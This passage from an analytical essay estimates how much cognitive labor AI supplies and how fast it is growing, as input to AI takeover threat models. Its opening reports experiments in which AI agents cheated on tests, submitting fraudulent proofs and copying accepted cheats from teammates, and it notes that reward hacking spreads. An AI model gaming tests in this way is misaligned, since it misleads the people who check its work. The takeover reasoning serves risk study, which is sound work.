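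Similar things have happened outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how fraudulent proofs from Google DeepMind agents working on mathematics got into a shared library, where other agents found them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an incident in which bad behavior seems to have spread through a swarm of agents, though it isn't clear how strongly.

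A rate measured on agents working alone can be badly wrong for the same agents in a group, which matters for the directed share. These agents only had to see what another agent had done, whereas Gleave's plotters would have to strike a bargain or trust one another.

Still, cheating on a task is very different from seeking power. A cheating agent is trying to pass the test it was given, and passing gives it no more money, computers or copies of itself. Vaid's two explanations for the spread are that the "accepted" label works as permission and that the record supplies a method that gets the code through. Neither requires the agent to have any aim beyond the task. The cheating was also recorded where anyone could read it, whereas a bid for power would have to stay hidden, probably through many tasks.

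The habit carried over to some extent. In one experiment, agents were given a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid also cites earlier studies in which reward hacking learned during training spread to unrelated tasks, so treating cheating as harmless would be rash.

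The results also differ between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test each of the 84 times it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. All the tasks were programming problems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

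## How much cognitive labor does AI supply, and how fast is it growing?

To convert a rate of misbehavior into an amount of labor, we need to multiply it by the total cognitive labor that AI supplies. Grace gave no total in 2022, but researchers have since estimated it roughly from either the number of AI chips in the world or the amount of text that AI systems process.

### Counting chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measures hardware in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip that can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A chip that can do twice as many operations per second counts as two H100-equivalents. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world had over 15 million H100-equivalents, which together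 need about twice as much power as New York City. By the end of March the total had reached 20.2 million, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch analysis.

Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock has been growing slightly faster than sales, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. If the sales trend continues, growth in the stock will eventually slow to 2.5-fold a year too. Either rate would bring the total to about 40 million H100-equivalents by December 2026.

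We can divide the March total by the running cost that Byrnes and Karnofsky used, 10¹⁴ operations per second for one human-level mind:

20.2 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹⁴ ≈ 400 million minds

That is already more than the 300 million copies Karnofsky imagined for 2036, but it assumes that every chip runs such minds at full speed. Epoch AI estimates that chips serving AI models reach only 5 to 30 percent of full speed, which would leave 20 to 120 million minds. Many chips also do other work, such as training new models or recommending videos, and no AI can yet do everything a remote worker does.

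The amount of computation needed to run a mind is even more uncertain. If a mind takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, the 400 million figure falls to 40 million. Under the Metaculus forecast that Byrnes rejected, it falls to about 130,000.

### From tokens to workers

Around September 2025, Epoch estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run, starting from text instead of the brain. AI models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The calculation has four steps.

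1. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running its models, as opposed to training them. At realistic speeds, these chips do about 10²⁵ operations a day.
2. GPT-5, its main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage data give a similar answer. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who reach the model through their own software, that makes 20 trillion. Epoch settled on 19 trillion.
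3. People think at about 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 240,000 tokens.
4. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

The last step assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch therefore tried another way to convert tokens into human work, using software tasks from METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which comes to 800,000 to 8 million for a working day.

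| What one worker's day is worth | Digital workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens (human thinking speed) | 80 million |
| 800,000 tokens (GPT-5 at its most economical on METR's tasks) | 24 million |
| 8 million tokens (GPT-5 at its least economical) | 2.4 million |
| One brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second, day and night | About 100,000 |

Epoch combined the token-based methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The brain-based figure is lower partly because it counts brains working 24 hours a day. If it counted people working eight-hour days, it would be about 350,000.

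The central estimate implies that each digital worker performs about 5 × 10¹³ operations per second while working. That is half of what Byrnes and Karnofsky assumed, so their figure looks reasonable for tasks that AI can do. But the estimate covers only those tasks. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs also include tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do.

Li and Bye (2026) give a newer estimate, based on working hours, in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They used the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, from 2025 through 2027 to work out how many chips companies could make and how many agents each chip could run at once. The full report behind their article, which Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes, estimates 33 to 171 million agents using the best current models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the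 week, 4.2 times as many as someone with a 40-hour job, so these agents could match the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers.

Counting all 8 billion people as knowledge workers, 140 to 700 million would be about 2 to 9 percent of the total. But companies won't use all the chips to run agents. Li and Bye assume in their revenue estimate that a fifth of the computing power serves paying customers, which would reduce the range to 28 to 140 million workers. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

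Comparing this range with the 7 million from 2025 would not give a reliable growth rate, because the two estimates differ in scope and in what they measure. The earlier one covers a single company and is meant to measure how much work gets done. Li and Bye count hours worldwide regardless of quality, so an hour an agent spends failing to fix a bug adds as much to their total as an hour spent fixing one.

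### Twenty-five times a year

The best-known growth calculation comes from William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that the stock of chips for running AI grows 2.5-fold a year and that the computation needed to run a system of a given ability falls tenfold a year, so the number of such systems the world can run grows 25-fold a year. Total human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, so on these figures AI's research effort is growing more than 500 times faster.

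They cite falling prices as evidence for the tenfold gain. A million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and less than three years later, a million tokens from a better model cost about $0.04. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch later found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, which supports a figure of this size. However, prices fall partly because chips improve, and the figure of 2.5 may already include some of that improvement, so multiplying it by ten could count the improvement twice.

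A bigger problem is that the tenfold gain applies to a fixed level of ability. The world can run far more systems as good as GPT-3.5 than it could in 2022, but hardly anyone wants them. Users move to newer models, which need more computation. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people would choose the newer models only if they were worth more than many older ones, so 25-fold should be an underestimate. This is a fair reply if the measure is useful work, but it doesn't help anyone trying to count workers.

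Algorithms may be improving faster than they assumed. They took the computation needed to train a model of a given quality to be falling threefold a year, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research.

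Karnofsky expected that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ operations, which by his calculation would be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. With 10²⁶ operations, the same calculation gives about 30,000 copies. But AI companies now own or rent far more hardware than a training run of that size needs, so the number of copies they can run depends mainly on how many chips they have in total, as Byrnes suggested.

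Growth in that stock could still limit AI labor. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens seems to grow about tenfold. If so, the best models will become more expensive to use, and many people will have to use smaller ones. Better chip design has eased the shortage a little. Li (2026) found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

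Even the slower of these rates is hard to reconcile with the slow arrival Grace sketched in 2022. Suppose AI does a thousandth as much thinking as humans, and human thinking grows by 4 percent a year. AI would catch up in a little over two years if its labor grew 25-fold a year, and in six and a half years if it grew threefold a year, about the rate at which the chip stock grew in 2025. For the transition to last thirty years, AI labor would have to grow by only about 31 percent a year.

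MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect current rates to continue forever. They think the largest training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as electrical power, probably within a decade. Together with better algorithms, that growth would still increase effective training computation about fivefold a year over the decade. This slowdown would lengthen the transition by years rather than decades.

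### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The growth rates so far assume that humans do most of the work of improving AI, and they could rise if AI took over much of that work. Google DeepMind looked for this effect internally and found no significant speedup, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's own index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organization.

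A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

These statements conflict less than they seem to. If each advance in AI is harder to find than the one before, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. AI could supply much of that extra effort without speeding up progress. It is also possible that Kavukcuoglu was speaking loosely, or that things changed in the latest models. The October report deserves more weight on whether growth is accelerating, because it compares progress with a trend.

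Other signs of rapid change are hard to interpret. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, in *Data Insights*, that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. This measures how much AI labor the researchers use, which could grow a thousandfold without speeding up their discoveries much. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

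The main reason for doubt is that researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas. Economists describe such combinations with a formula called a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function. With equal weights on computing power *C* and research labor *L*, the rate of progress is

(½*C*ʳ + ½*L*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ

Here *r* measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *r* is positive, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is negative, a fixed supply of chips limits the speed of progress, however many researchers there are. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research group Forethought considers a value of −0.2. At that value, with the chips fixed, ten times as much labor makes progress 2.8 times as fast, a thousand times as much makes it about 10 times as fast, and unlimited labor makes it only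 about 30 times as fast.

A thirtyfold speedup would still fit thirty years of progress into one, so a ceiling that high would do little to keep the arrival slow. The ceiling would be much lower if *r* were more negative, but nobody knows whether *r* is negative. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fitted two versions of the formula to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Labor and computing power could replace each other in the simpler version, but not in the version that accounted for the growing size of the leading models.

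Adding researchers may also help less than the formula implies. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory can double its output by doing everything twice, but a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing. A million AI researchers will therefore accomplish far less than a million times as much as one, unless they have a million different things to do and a way to combine the results.

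### More code, few more products

Some work does divide that well. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large class of mathematical structures. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents finished in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, according to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

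Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match either.

The likely explanation is a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process because it hasn't sped up with the rest. Before a company releases a program, people have to decide what it should do, review the code, test it and agree that it is ready. If writing code took 36 percent of the time and everything else took 64 percent, making the coding 2.8 times as fast (a 180 percent rise) would raise releases by 30 percent. Making it instantaneous would raise them by only 56 percent. These shares are a guess that fits the two results, and 180 percent is the top of a range, but the example shows how a large increase in labor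 can produce a much smaller increase in output.

The mathematicians' agents mostly avoided this problem. They could break the proof into many small statements, a computer could check each one almost instantly, and the work counted as finished whether or not anyone wanted the result. They were also translating a proof that people had already found. So the project is good evidence that a small group can direct a great deal of AI labor at a checkable task, but weaker evidence about tasks where nobody knows what a correct answer looks like.

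Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan build a wider argument on this difference in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They argue that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this automation would end in superintelligence.

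AI's performance at ordinary work offers some support for this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its general index of AI capability. Still, in an Epoch survey of 1,106 employed Americans, one in five said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor.

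Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is more convincing for the economy than for AI takeover. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before AI changes how it treats patients. An AI system pursuing its own aims would not have to wait for hospitals to do this, but it would still need money, equipment and probably human help, all of which take time to get. The governments and companies that would have to stop it are human organizations, though, so they would be slow too.

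### How much of the slow arrival is left?

AI probably supplied a small share of the world's useful thinking in 2025, which fits reasonably well with one part of Grace's 2022 picture. This estimate rests on OpenAI's 7 million digital workers, a number about two orders of magnitude below Epoch's figure for the world's working population. The gap between coding activity and releases also suggests that AI's share of finished work is smaller than its share of hours or tokens.

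Grace's picture of slow growth over several decades fits badly with current trends. Chips, efficiency and usage are all growing several-fold a year, and Li and Bye expect enough hardware by the end of 2027 for agents to work more hours than all American knowledge workers. Grace could reply that her picture concerned superhuman systems, and that models which fall short of Epoch's standard for employees don't count. The slow period would then start later, but a slow start would be less likely, because companies would already have tens of millions of chips on which to run the new systems. AI's share of the thinking might therefore never be minuscule.

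None of these figures shows how much AI labor a takeover would require, and there is no human output at that task to compare against. If a takeover can be split into many separate pieces with quick feedback, like checking a long proof, a few million digital workers might accomplish far more than one would expect from their number. If it is more like releasing software, they might spend most of their time waiting for people and materials.

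The threshold also depends on how much AI labor defends humanity. The figures for chips, tokens and hours include both that labor and AI labor used against humanity, so humanity could be safe or overwhelmed at the same total.
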